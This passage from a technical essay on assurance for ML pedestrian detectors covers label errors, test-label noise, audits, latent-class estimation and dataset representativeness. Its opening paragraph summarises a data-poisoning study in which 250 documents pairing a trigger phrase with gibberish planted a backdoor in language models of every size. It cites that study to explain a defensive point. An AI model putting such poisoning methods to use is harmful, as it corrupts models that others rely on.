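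### What an overall error rate can support

The percentage of bad examples in training data can be a misleading guide to their effect, as research on data poisoning shows. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful training examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes on text that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Accidental errors are rarely this effective, because the attackers' documents all paired the same response with a cue that appeared nowhere else. But a labelling rule that is consistently wrong about one rare type of wheelchair would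 also pair a rare cue with the same wrong response, and adding ordinary street scenes would not dilute it.

An overall error rate can still support a limited claim. Suppose every example has a clear right answer, and a share r of the labels is wrong. With a cut-off of one half, the errors can change the best decision only for kinds of example where at least half the labels are wrong. Such examples can make up at most 2r of the data, because a larger share would contain more than r errors. If a thorough audit finds that r is 1%, the carmaker can therefore argue that the errors change the best decision for no more than 2% of examples like those in its dataset. Its detector may still fail to reach the best decision, because training on limited data adds other mistakes.

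The rate also doesn't show who is in the 2%. If wheelchair users account for one pedestrian in 1,000, annotators could have missed every one of them without pushing r above 1%. The assurance case therefore needs separate error rates for the groups and conditions that matter for safety. If reviewers find a random sample of 60 wheelchair users in the training images and all 60 have correct labels, then by the rule of three the error rate for wheelchair users is below 5% with 95% confidence, far below the 50% at which the best decision would change. The reviewers have to search the full images, because the existing boxes include only the people the annotators found.

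## What do wrong test labels do to a claim about performance?

If 1% of the carmaker's test labels are wrong, a perfect detector will score 99%, while a detector that repeats every mistake in the labels will score 100%. The score measures how often the detector matches the labels, not how often it is right. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) calls the rate measured against possibly faulty labels the "disagreement rate", to distinguish it from the true error rate. The US Food and Drug Administration makes the same distinction in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which tells manufacturers who compare a new test with an imperfect one to report "percent agreement" instead of accuracy.

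Let e be the detector's true error rate, v the error rate of the test labels, and d the rate at which the detector and the labels disagree. The carmaker can measure d and wants to know e, but usually has only a rough idea of v.

### If the mistakes are independent

Suppose there are two classes, pedestrian and background. The detector and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer, and the test counts it as a success. If their errors are independent, the detector alone is wrong with probability e(1 − v), and the label alone with probability v(1 − e). Adding these gives

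d = e + v − 2ev

and solving for e gives

e = (d − v) / (1 − 2v)

*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) studies this case, in which the engineers know v and the errors are independent.

Take a detector with e = 0.1% and labels with v = 1%. Then d = 0.001 + 0.01 − 0.00002, or about 1.1%, and roughly ten in eleven disagreements are the labels' fault. The engineers see only the 1.1%, and their estimate of e depends heavily on what they assume about v:

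| Assumed v | Estimated e |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.30% |
| 0.9% | 0.20% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.002% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in v is enough to double the estimate or reduce it to zero. The error rate in the last row is negative, which is impossible, so something in the assumptions doesn't fit the data. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of software that looks for strokes in head scans, uses the same kind of check. It corrects the results with 50,000 random draws of plausible error rates for the radiologists, discards the draws that imply a negative number of patients, and reports the share that remain.

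Real labels also tend to err more in one direction than the other. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for human graders who accept a share s of right answers and a share α of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is θ, the graders will report

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

When true accuracy is 99.9%, α hardly matters because so few answers are wrong. Graders who catch every wrong answer but also reject 1% of the right ones will report an error rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

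Even a precisely known v has a cost, because noisy labels add random variation. Lam and Stork worked out how many noisy test examples are worth one perfectly labelled example, and found that the number can be "surprisingly low". Comparing the variances of the two estimates of e gives

d(1 − d) / [(1 − 2v)² e(1 − e)]

For e = 10% and v = 1%, this is about 1.1, so the noise has almost no effect. For e = 0.1% and the same v, it is about 11, so the carmaker's 20,000 test examples are no more informative than about 1,800 correctly labeled ones. Lam and Stork's reassurance therefore holds for mediocre models but not for very good ones.

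### If they are not

Without independence, the engineers can only put limits on e. Whenever the detector is wrong, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong too, so e can't exceed d + v. By the same reasoning, d can't exceed e + v, and v can't exceed e + d. Together these give

|d − v| ≤ e ≤ d + v

which holds for any number of classes. In the example above, e could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.1%.

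*Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that the best spam filters had error rates below 0.5%, while people who sorted email by hand got 3% to 7% of it wrong. If 6% of the test labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could have a measured error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. A filter with a true error rate of 1% could measure anywhere from 5% to 7%, so it might appear to be the better of the two.

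The most misleading result is d = 0, where the detector matches every label. If v is 1%, the detector is then wrong wherever the labels are, so e is exactly 1%, while the independence formula would give about −1%. The detector could match every label in this way if people behind glass made up 1% of the test cases and both the training and the test labels called them background. When labels are imperfect, the earlier bound of 0.015%, for 20,000 test images without a miss, applies only to d. If the carmaker knows only that v is at most 1%, the bound on e is about 1%, nearly 70 times as high.

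Models vary in how much they reproduce the mistakes in their labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) covers the extreme case by comparing a model with the labels it was trained on. After two passes through the data, the share of labels the model disagreed with was close to the share that were wrong. After 40 passes, it disagreed with between 0.0% and 1.9% of the labels, although 8% to 58% were wrong. Test labels are not in the training data, so a model can't memorise them one by one, but it can still learn a consistent mistake.

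In Khan and Misri's study, a language model produced both the training labels and the test labels. An independent labeller disagreed with 37 of the 1,065 test labels. The trained model departed from the original label more often on those 37 items (39.9%) than on the others (12.2%), but it still gave the original label on about 60% of the 37. Either it had learned some of the language model's mistakes, or the independent labeller was often wrong, and these figures can't show which.

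### What an audit can establish

The carmaker can estimate v by having reviewers check a random sample of its test labels. If they check 300 and find no errors, v is at most 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. A single error would raise that bound to about 1.6%. Showing that v is at most 0.01% takes 30,000 labels without an error. At a minute per label, that is 500 hours, compared with five for the 300. The carmaker could instead recheck every label in the test set, which would remove the sampling uncertainty but not the reviewers' own mistakes.

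Those mistakes set a limit on any audit. Suppose that 1% of the original labels are wrong and that Ann and Ben both check all of them. Ann lets 10% of the wrong labels pass, and Ben lets 5% pass. If their misses are independent, 0.5% of the wrong labels get past both, which leaves v at 0.005%. If Ben misses only labels that Ann also misses, 5% get through and v is 0.05%, ten times as high. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same pair of error rates and give the general formula for the share that both checkers miss:

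p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses.

Gorbett and colleagues estimated ρ for pairs of language models that judged the same factual claims. When they used one simple method to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. If Ann and Ben had a correlation of 0.26, they would both miss about 2.2% of the wrong labels, more than four times as many as if their misses were independent. Choosing checkers from different families helped little, and the accuracy of the individual checkers mattered more. Models from different families both accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for models of the same family. With another method of reading the verdicts, the rate was slightly lower for models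 of the same family.

Different people can also make the same labelling mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz had 80,476 emails that two members of the public had each sorted into spam and legitimate mail, as well as more careful labels from the organisers of a research competition. Each set of public labels differed from the careful ones on about 6.9% of the emails. If the two people had made mistakes independently, both would have differed from the organisers on about 380 emails, but they both did on 1,467. Some of these may be the organisers' errors. Cormack and Kołcz think an error rate of about 0.5% is reasonable for the careful labels, which would be about 400 emails and would explain only part of the excess.

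Asking each question in two opposite forms can expose some mistakes that reviewers share, even if nobody knows the right answers. If two checkers both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is greater than 72, they have certainly made a mistake together. Gorbett and colleagues give an example with 100 such pairs of statements, where both checkers accept the false statement in ten pairs. In six of those, they also accept the true statement and so contradict themselves, but the other four mistakes look just like correct answers. The carmaker could ask whether a patch contains a person and, separately, whether it is free of people. This would catch careless reviewers, but not reviewers who consistently follow a bad rule about glass.

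### Rechecking only the disagreements

To save money, engineers often send reviewers only the cases in which the model and the label disagree. This always flatters the model. The FDA guidance calls the practice discrepant resolution and advises against it, with an example of 220 people who take a new medical test and an older, imperfect one. A definitive test would give these results:

| | New test right | New test wrong | Total |
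|---|---|---|---|
| The two tests agree | 204 | 7 | 211 |
| The two tests disagree | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 212 | 8 | 220 |

The tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. If investigators apply the definitive test only to the nine disagreements, they will find that the new test was right in eight. Correcting the older results for those eight people raises agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. This overstates the new test's true accuracy, which is 212 of 220, or 96.4%, because it counts as correct seven people for whom both tests were wrong and whom the investigators never rechecked. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise agreement but never lower it. Even settling the nine disagreements by coin flip would raise agreement to about 98% on average.

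More generally, let b be the share of cases in which the model and the label are both wrong. A perfect recheck of the disagreements finds all of the model's errors except those, so it gives an error rate of e − b instead of e. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that errors in the reference can make the original score too low, so the revised score is always higher but not always further from the truth.

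Their solution is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well. Suppose the carmaker's detector agrees with the labels on 19,760 of 20,000 test patches. Reviewers look at all 240 disagreements and find that the detector was wrong in 30 and the label in 210. Stopping there would give an error rate of 30/20,000, or 0.15%. The reviewers then check a random 1,000 of the agreements, without seeing the label or the detector's output, and find four in which both were wrong. That is 0.4% of the sample, which suggests about 79 such cases among the 19,760. The estimates become

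e ≈ (30 + 79) / 20,000 ≈ 0.55%

v ≈ (210 + 79) / 20,000 ≈ 1.4%

The true error rate is probably more than three times what the disagreements alone suggested. With only four cases, e could plausibly lie between about 0.26% and 1.2%. Even if the reviewers had found no shared errors in the sample, by the rule of three there could still have been up to 59 in total, and e could have been as high as 0.45%.

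This method makes no assumption about independence, and it can take much less work than rechecking everything. In an invented example by Hawkins and colleagues, the results of two tests divide 3,000 specimens into four groups, and a definitive test is then run on 200 from each group, 800 in all. This estimates the share of diseased specimens that the new test detects about as precisely as running the definitive test on 1,450 specimens chosen without regard to the groups. But the method requires reviewers who are nearly always right. If Ann and Ben make the same mistakes about glass as the annotators, they will approve the agreements they were supposed to question.

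### Estimating errors without the right answers

Medical researchers often have no definitive test, so they use latent-class models, which treat each patient's true state as unknown and infer it from where several imperfect tests agree and disagree. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) recounts that Dawid and Skene introduced an influential version in 1979 for cases where doctors disagree about patients.

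It may seem impossible to find error rates without knowing any right answers, but three sources are enough if their errors are independent. The formula for d can be rewritten as 1 − 2d = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2v). Suppose that the detector, the labels and a team of reviewers each classify the same patches, and that each source errs equally often on pedestrians and background. Write d₁ for the disagreement between detector and labels, d₂ for detector and reviewers, and d₃ for labels and reviewers. The error rates of the labels and the reviewers then cancel out:

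(1 − 2e)² = (1 − 2d₁)(1 − 2d₂) / (1 − 2d₃)

If the true error rates are 2% for the detector, 4% for the labels and 5% for the reviewers, the detector disagrees with the labels 5.84% of the time and with the reviewers 6.8% of the time, and the labels and reviewers disagree 8.6% of the time. Applied to these three disagreement rates, the formula gives the detector's true error rate of 2%.

Now suppose that the labels share every one of the detector's mistakes, while the reviewers remain independent of both. The disagreement rate between detector and labels falls to 2%, and the other two disagreement rates stay the same. The formula then estimates an error rate of about zero for the detector, 2% for the labels and 6.8% for the reviewers, whose work hasn't changed. It attributes the mistakes that the detector and labels share to the reviewers, the only source that could have exposed them.

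Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived the estimates for the more general medical case. They concluded that the estimates "have no basis" when independence fails, and cautioned against using the approach in practice. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested whether the data would reveal such a failure. They simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Across 504 combinations of settings, the usual checks identified the dependent pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the two independent tests 50% to 65% of the time. The model typically overstated, by about nine percentage points, the share of patients that the dependent tests detect.

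Newer models can allow for dependence between tests, but they work best when researchers already know which tests depend on each other. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found large improvements when they specified the right pairs. When they used the model to find the pairs, it often failed to converge if the pattern was complex. Su's method, which estimates a classifier's score from its answers and the faulty labels, also permits dependent labellers, but it needs a good initial description of how they err, and the experiments used independent labellers. The FDA warns that different latent-class models can fit the same data equally well and give very different accuracies, and it recommends reporting the range. The carmaker would have about the weakest case for assuming independence if the same annotators labelled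 both the detector's training data and the test set.

### Very low permitted failure rates

Suppose the carmaker has to show that its detector is wrong in at most one case in a million. Because e can be as high as d + v, a perfect score isn't enough unless v is also below one in a million. To confirm that by sampling, reviewers would have to check about three million labels and find no errors, and they would have to be reliable enough to notice an error if there were one. Rechecking only the cases where the detector and the label agree would take about as many checks to show that b is at most one in a million. A larger test set with the same kind of labels would reduce the uncertainty about d but wouldn't change v.

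If the requirement concerns only missed pedestrians, the difficulty starts at much looser targets. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 test patches really show pedestrians, and the detector may miss one in 1,000, which is four. If the annotators and the detector all overlook the same four people, those misses use up the whole allowance, but they are hidden among about 16,000 patches that both the labels and the detector marked as having no pedestrian. A random sample of 1,000 of these patches would contain none of the four about 77% of the time. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on places where shared mistakes are likely, such as shop windows and parked vans, and weight the results by how common those places are.

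The carmaker can also use answers that don't depend on anyone interpreting the image. On a test track, engineers know where each person is standing because they chose the positions, so v can be close to zero. Such a test can support a much stricter claim about e, but only for the scenes the engineers thought to stage.

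## What makes data representative, and how is that tested?

Even with perfect labels, a test score depends on which cases are in the test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that recognises 95% of the cats and 85% of the dogs in photographs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a test of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a test with that mix should give (4 × 95 + 3 × 85)/7, or 90.7%.

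Most developers would call both test sets unrepresentative. They would also agree that the carmaker's images should be representative of the streets where its customers drive, but they would agree less about what "representative" means.

### One word, several meanings

In 1979, the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller sorted the uses of "representative sample" into six groups, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, apply to machine learning:

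- general praise for the data, with no evidence behind it
- the absence of selective forces, so that nothing made some members of the population likelier to get in than others
- a miniature of the population, with the same proportions
- a typical or ideal member
- coverage, which means that every relevant kind of member appears, in whatever numbers
- a vague term that the writer makes precise later by describing the sampling method

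In the earlier example, one crossing scene in 1,000 includes a wheelchair user, so a dataset that is a miniature of real crossings would show a wheelchair user in 0.1% of its images. A dataset with 500 scenes for each kind of road user would have coverage instead. A picture of one adult crossing in daylight might be typical.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard checked which meanings of "representative" appeared in papers that introduced datasets at two 2021 conferences, 108 at NeurIPS (machine learning) and 32 at ICCV (computer vision). Nearly all the papers described how they had sampled. Coverage was the next most common meaning, appearing in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and 84% of the ICCV papers, while the miniature meaning appeared in 14% and 31%. About one paper in twelve simply asserted that its data were representative. One called its passages from Wikipedia "representative of all the possible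 temporal-sensitive information".

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the argument over what makes data representative to the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer, who proposed representative samples to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Kiaer wanted an "approximate miniature" of the population, like a small barrel whose contents match those of a large one in every sample taken, so that people can study the small barrel and draw conclusions about the large one. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match the population on everything, because nobody can check every variable and the match would also have to hold for every combination of variables.

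Early statisticians disagreed about whether to get close to a representative sample by selecting at random or by deliberately matching on known variables. To estimate the average length of people's right arms by matching, you could measure the right arms of people whose left arms are close to the average length, which works because the two lengths are closely correlated. The carmaker could match its images to local weather records, but it would learn little from this about how often wheelchair users cross the road.

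In 1934, Jerzy Neyman helped settle the matter in favour of random methods. He saw difficulties in defining a representative sample, so he defined a representative method instead. In the theory that grew from this work, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, though the chances needn't be equal. A single sample can still misrepresent the population by chance, but statisticians can calculate how far off it is likely to be.

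### Real frequencies or rare hazards

The carmaker has good reasons to want both a miniature and coverage. A miniature gives the average failure rate directly, but only about 20 of its 20,000 test images would include a wheelchair user. If the detector missed two of those 20, its true miss rate for wheelchair users could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Training and stress tests need far more images of wheelchair users than a miniature would contain.

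Favouring rare cases in a training sample can raise a model's overall error. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured this effect with census data on 195,665 working people in California. They trained simple linear models to predict income, each on a fifth of the available training data. A sample that kept the population's mix of age, sex and race gave almost the same error as the full training data (0.7915 compared with 0.7912, in squared units of log income). A second sample favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics, and its error was 5% higher, at 0.8321. However, it reduced a measure of the disparity between White people and Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the data, by about a third. A different way of choosing a diverse sample raised the error by only 1% and lowered the disparity by 11%.

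The disparity measure compares the distributions of predicted incomes, so a lower value doesn't mean that the predictions for Native Americans became more accurate. A linear model also has little capacity to learn separate patterns for a small group, and a neural network might gain more from the extra examples. Wiesbrock wants training data, like test data, to follow real frequencies, and warns of systematic distortions otherwise. The census results confirm that departing from real frequencies can hurt average performance, but also that the loss can be small. That loss may well be worth accepting for a detector that would otherwise have only 80 training scenes with wheelchair users.

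In testing, the two aims are easier to reconcile, because the carmaker can over-sample the rare scenes and then weight the results. Suppose it tests the detector on these scenes:

| Kind of scene | Number tested | Failures | Failure rate | Share on the street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wheelchair user | 18,000 | 180 | 1% | 99.9% |
| Wheelchair user | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 0.1% |

The raw failure rate is 380/20,000, or 1.9%, which describes no real street. Weighting each rate by its share on the street gives

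0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 10% ≈ 1.01%

The engineers also know that the failure rate for scenes with wheelchair users is between 9% and 11%, which a miniature of the same size could not have shown. Wiesbrock recommends this kind of weighting for old test results too, if engineers can sort the test cases into the right groups. Survey researchers mean much the same thing when they call a sample "weighted to be representative".

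Weighting assumes that the test scenes of each kind resemble the real scenes of that kind. If the crew staged all 2,000 wheelchair scenes in sunshine, weighting them can't show how well the detector works for wheelchair users in the rain. Weighting also can't correct for a case that is missing from the test set, and it reduces precision when the set has too few images of a common case. Suppose that night driving makes up 40% of journeys but only 1% of the 20,000 test images. Each of the 200 night images must then count as 40. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the square of the total weight by the total of the squared weights. By that formula, the 20,000 images give only about as much precision as 1,200 images in the right proportions.

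Even a correctly weighted average can hide an unacceptable error rate for one group. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that may miss at most one in 100 million people on a railway track. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people. With equal numbers of each, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system appears to meet the requirement. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately and testing each group on data that match the conditions in which its members appear.

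### What 2.3 million voters are worth

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows why the sampling method usually matters even when a dataset is large. Suppose a dataset records a fraction f of a population of N cases. Let G be the quantity of interest, such as 1 if the detector would fail on a case and 0 if it wouldn't. Let R be 1 for a recorded case and 0 for an unrecorded one.

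The average of G over the recorded cases is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is always 0 or 1. Writing ρ for the correlation between R and G, and σ for the standard deviation of G, gives

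sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It measures whether cases with high values of G are more likely to get into the data. The other two factors measure how much of the population is missing and how much G varies. The identity is algebra, so it holds however the data were collected, as long as the recorded values are right.

Meng applied it to the American presidential election of 2016. Survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. Imagine a sample of 1% of the 230 million eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, with the same correlation. A genuinely random sample of m people has a mean squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives

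m = f / ((1 − f)ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 404

The 2.3 million responses are therefore worth about 400 random ones. If opinion was evenly split, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. An analyst who treated the sample as random would report a margin of error of 0.06 points. Meng warns that the more data analysts have, the more confident they become in a wrong estimate. Even a small difference in response rates can produce a correlation of 0.005, such as 0.95% of Trump's supporters responding and 1.05% of everyone else.

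The carmaker's case can be just as bad. Suppose the detector would fail in 1% of all encounters at crossings, but the crew is half as likely to record those encounters as the others because it prefers dry daylight. The measured failure rate will be about 0.5%, and it would stay the same if the crew collected ten times as many images in the same way. By Meng's measure, the 20,000 test images also give an estimate only about as accurate as 400 random ones would. The rule of three doesn't apply either, because the images are not a random sample.

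Meng could estimate ρ because officials later counted the votes. The carmaker has no such count, since the failure rate on the street is what it wants to find out. But it can compare the shares of night, rain and other conditions in its images with outside figures. This would reveal a shortage of rain images if the crew stays home when it rains, but it won't detect selection by a condition that nobody compared.

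### Comparing a dataset with its target

Aviation engineers have tried to turn this comparison into a routine check. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, used the example of a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in ground maintenance. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the study compared the durations of different flight regimes with the bell-shaped distributions prescribed in the operational design domain (ODD).

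Its main tool was the chi-squared test. Engineers divide the range of a parameter into bins, count the data in each bin (O) and work out how many the target distribution would put there (E). They then add up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

If the data came from the target distribution, χ² would exceed a certain threshold only 5% of the time, so the engineers reject any dataset whose χ² exceeds it. ForMuLA found that the test could reject data that looked like a good match, and that the result depended on the chosen significance level. Its dataset was also small, which left some bins with few or no expected cases and made the test less reliable.

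Large datasets cause a different problem. Suppose that 30% of the carmaker's images should show night. With two bins, the threshold is 3.84. A set of 100 images with 22 night images gives χ² = 64/30 + 64/70 ≈ 3.0, which passes. A set of 100,000 with 30,500 night images gives χ² ≈ 11.9, which fails, even though its 30.5% share is much closer to the target. The test can miss a large mismatch in a small dataset but reject a large dataset for a trivial one, so an engineer could pass it by deleting images.

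Stefani and colleagues ran into this problem with 1.97 million rows of data from simulated near-collisions between aircraft. The data came from earlier experiments with two neural networks, one that advises an aircraft to turn away from an intruder and one that advises it to climb or descend. The chi-squared test rejected the fit of every parameter to its target distribution. This included the time left until the aircraft would be closest, which was spread almost perfectly evenly, as the target required. The test also assumes that rows are independent, but rows recorded moments apart in the same encounter are not, so its results would be doubtful even without the problem of sample size.

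They replaced the test with two measures of how large a mismatch is. Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size:

V = √(χ²/n)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, compares the share P that the target puts in each bin with the share Q in the data:

KL = Σ P × log(P/Q)

Both are zero for a perfect match. For the carmaker's 100,000 images, V is about 0.011 and KL about 0.00006, and neither would change if there were ten times as many images in the same proportions. Stefani and colleagues rate V as excellent below 0.10, good below 0.20, moderate below 0.30, poor below 0.40 and a failure above that. The corresponding limits for KL are 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. They obtained these results:

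| Parameter | Target shape | Bins filled | KL | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Climb or descend** | | | | |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| **Turn** | | | | |
| Distance to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
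| Bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Intruder's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

In the relative altitude row, the data fill nearly 90% of the bins, but most of the data lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. This is a failure by KL but good by V. Stefani and colleagues explain that KL reacts strongly to empty bins, which they treat as if each held one case in a million. If 1% of the target's cases fall in such a bin, it adds 0.01 × ln(10,000), or about 0.09, to KL, but only 0.01 to V². They recommend using both measures, because each can catch problems that the other misses.

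But much of the disagreement may come from a calculation error. By the formula for V, χ² equals nV². For time to closest approach in the climb-or-descend data, χ² is at most about 3, and a test with 100 bins rejects only above about 123. The data should have passed easily, but the paper reports that the test rejected them. The paper's discussion describes V as also divided by the degrees of freedom, here 99 (the number of bins minus one). If so, the published V values for parameters with 100 bins are too small by a factor of √99, or about ten, for the thresholds used.

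Correcting for this raises V for relative altitude to about 1.67, a clear failure that agrees with KL. It also raises V for distance to the intruder from 0.02 to 0.21, which changes the rating from excellent to moderate. KL supports the corrected value for distance, because V² is close to twice KL when a mismatch is small, so a KL of 0.0236 implies a V of about 0.22. Relative altitude fails regardless of V or KL, because it does not meet the paper's requirement that every bin contain at least one case, which applies before the engineers look at either measure.

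The thresholds are a weaker point. Those for V come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen's conventions for small, medium and large effects in behavioural research, and those for KL from common interpretations in statistics. Stefani and colleagues present the thresholds as guidance and accept that they still have to be tied to how much each parameter matters for safety. Otherwise, the carmaker's dataset could be rated excellent without showing any wheelchair users. If the target puts them in 0.1% of scenes and the dataset has none, KL is about 0.006 and V about 0.03, both within the excellent range. Only the rule about empty bins would catch the omission, and a single image would satisfy that rule.

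The method also checks one parameter at a time. A dataset can exactly match its targets of 30% night images and 20% rain images, yet contain no images of rain at night. Stefani and colleagues leave such combinations to a separate check of completeness.

Aircraft data such as altitude and speed are easy to sort into bins because they are already numbers. Cofer (2023), in the Collins Aerospace talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proposes limiting the first highly safety-critical networks in aviation to a small number of well-defined numerical inputs, which excludes images. The carmaker would first have to tag its images for light, weather and much else, and wrong tags could make a bad match look good.

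### Where does the target come from?

All these measures compare a dataset with a target distribution that someone has specified. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Stefani and colleagues recommend basing the target on real-world data where possible, then on reference simulations, then on physical reasoning, and last on expert knowledge or existing standards. In their own demonstration, they relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions.

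The altitude result therefore compares a simulator with an expert's assumption, and doesn't show which is closer to real air traffic. Stefani and colleagues concede that the target may be wrong, since realistic encounters concentrate at small differences in altitude. The good results for time to closest approach aren't much evidence about the real world either. If a simulation records an encounter at regular intervals as the aircraft approach each other, the remaining times will be spread evenly almost by construction, which is also why Stefani and colleagues say they chose an even target. As with Smith's proofs, the check shows that two descriptions are consistent, but both may leave out the same part of the world.

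The white paper's claim is slightly too strong, because random selection doesn't require a known distribution. Chasalow and Levy cite the statistician Margaret Hogg, who argued that only a random sample lets people extend conclusions from variables they have tested to those they can't test. If customers agreed, the carmaker could save images from random moments in their journeys. The images would represent conditions nobody had listed, in roughly the right proportions. But they would represent only those customers' journeys in the cars they already own, so they wouldn't represent a city where the carmaker hasn't sold any cars.

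Where random selection is impossible, Wiesbrock proposes making the target explicit enough for people to check and correct. The method starts with an ontology, a structured description of the things and conditions that can occur in the ODD, and adds probabilities. In a railway example, modellers enter the overall shares of urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines, and the overall frequencies of sharp and gentle curves. They then specify how these are related, such as that high-speed lines tend to have gentler curves. An algorithm calculates the full joint distribution from these inputs, which makes the model easier to maintain than a table with a probability for every combination.

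Engineers can compare the individual frequencies in such a model with published statistics and test its stated relationships against real data. Customers and auditors can also read the model and raise objections. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments, even rough statistical models gave significantly better results than choosing test cases only to cover combinations.

This is a good reply to the charge that targets are arbitrary, though targets are still abstractions. An explicit target also lets the carmaker find out which of its assumptions matter. In the weighted test above, if the true share of scenes with wheelchair users could be anything from 0.05% to 0.5%, the average failure rate changes by only 0.04 percentage points. But if the detector fails in 5% of night scenes and 1% of day scenes, and the share of night driving could be anything from 20% to 40%, the average could be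 anywhere from 1.8% to 2.6%. The carmaker should therefore spend its money on finding out how much its customers drive at night.

The railway example also shows how much modellers may have to assume. For simplicity, Wiesbrock gives every permitted number of track sections the same probability and ignores that drivers slow down as they approach a level crossing. Overall frequencies also don't determine how often conditions occur together. If 30% of driving is at night and 20% is in rain, rainy nights could make up anywhere from 0% to 20% of driving, and the model's figure depends on how the modeller assumes night and rain are related.

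Published statistics can also describe a different population from the one the dataset should represent. In the example of cats and dogs, Wiesbrock uses the ratio of pets in Germany as the ratio in German photographs, though dogs may be photographed more often because they go for walks while many cats stay indoors. The carmaker would make the same mistake if it used the share of wheelchair users in the population as their share at crossings, because some may avoid crossings with high kerbs. And if the carmaker's ontology has no entry for wheelchair users, a dataset without any can still match the target perfectly.

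## How can developers find out which conditions are missing?

A dataset can match every target distribution and still lack whole combinations of conditions. Engineers usually check for completeness by listing conditions and ticking off those the data contain. In *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) advise developers to identify the variables that describe the operational domain, trace every training and test set to them, and represent each situation sufficiently. They concede that it is difficult to say how much data is sufficient.

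### Counting combinations

Suppose the ODD for the pedestrian detector has ten parameters, such as light, weather, distance and how much of the person is hidden. The engineers divide each parameter into four values. Light, for example, could be day, dusk, night with street lamps or night without them. The engineers tag every image with one value for each parameter, then count the values and combinations that occur.

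| What has to appear | Calculation | Number | Images needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 10 × 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Every pair of values | 45 pairs of parameters × 4² | 720 | 16 |
| Every triple of values | 120 triples of parameters × 4³ | 7,680 | 64 |
| Every full combination | 4¹⁰ | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

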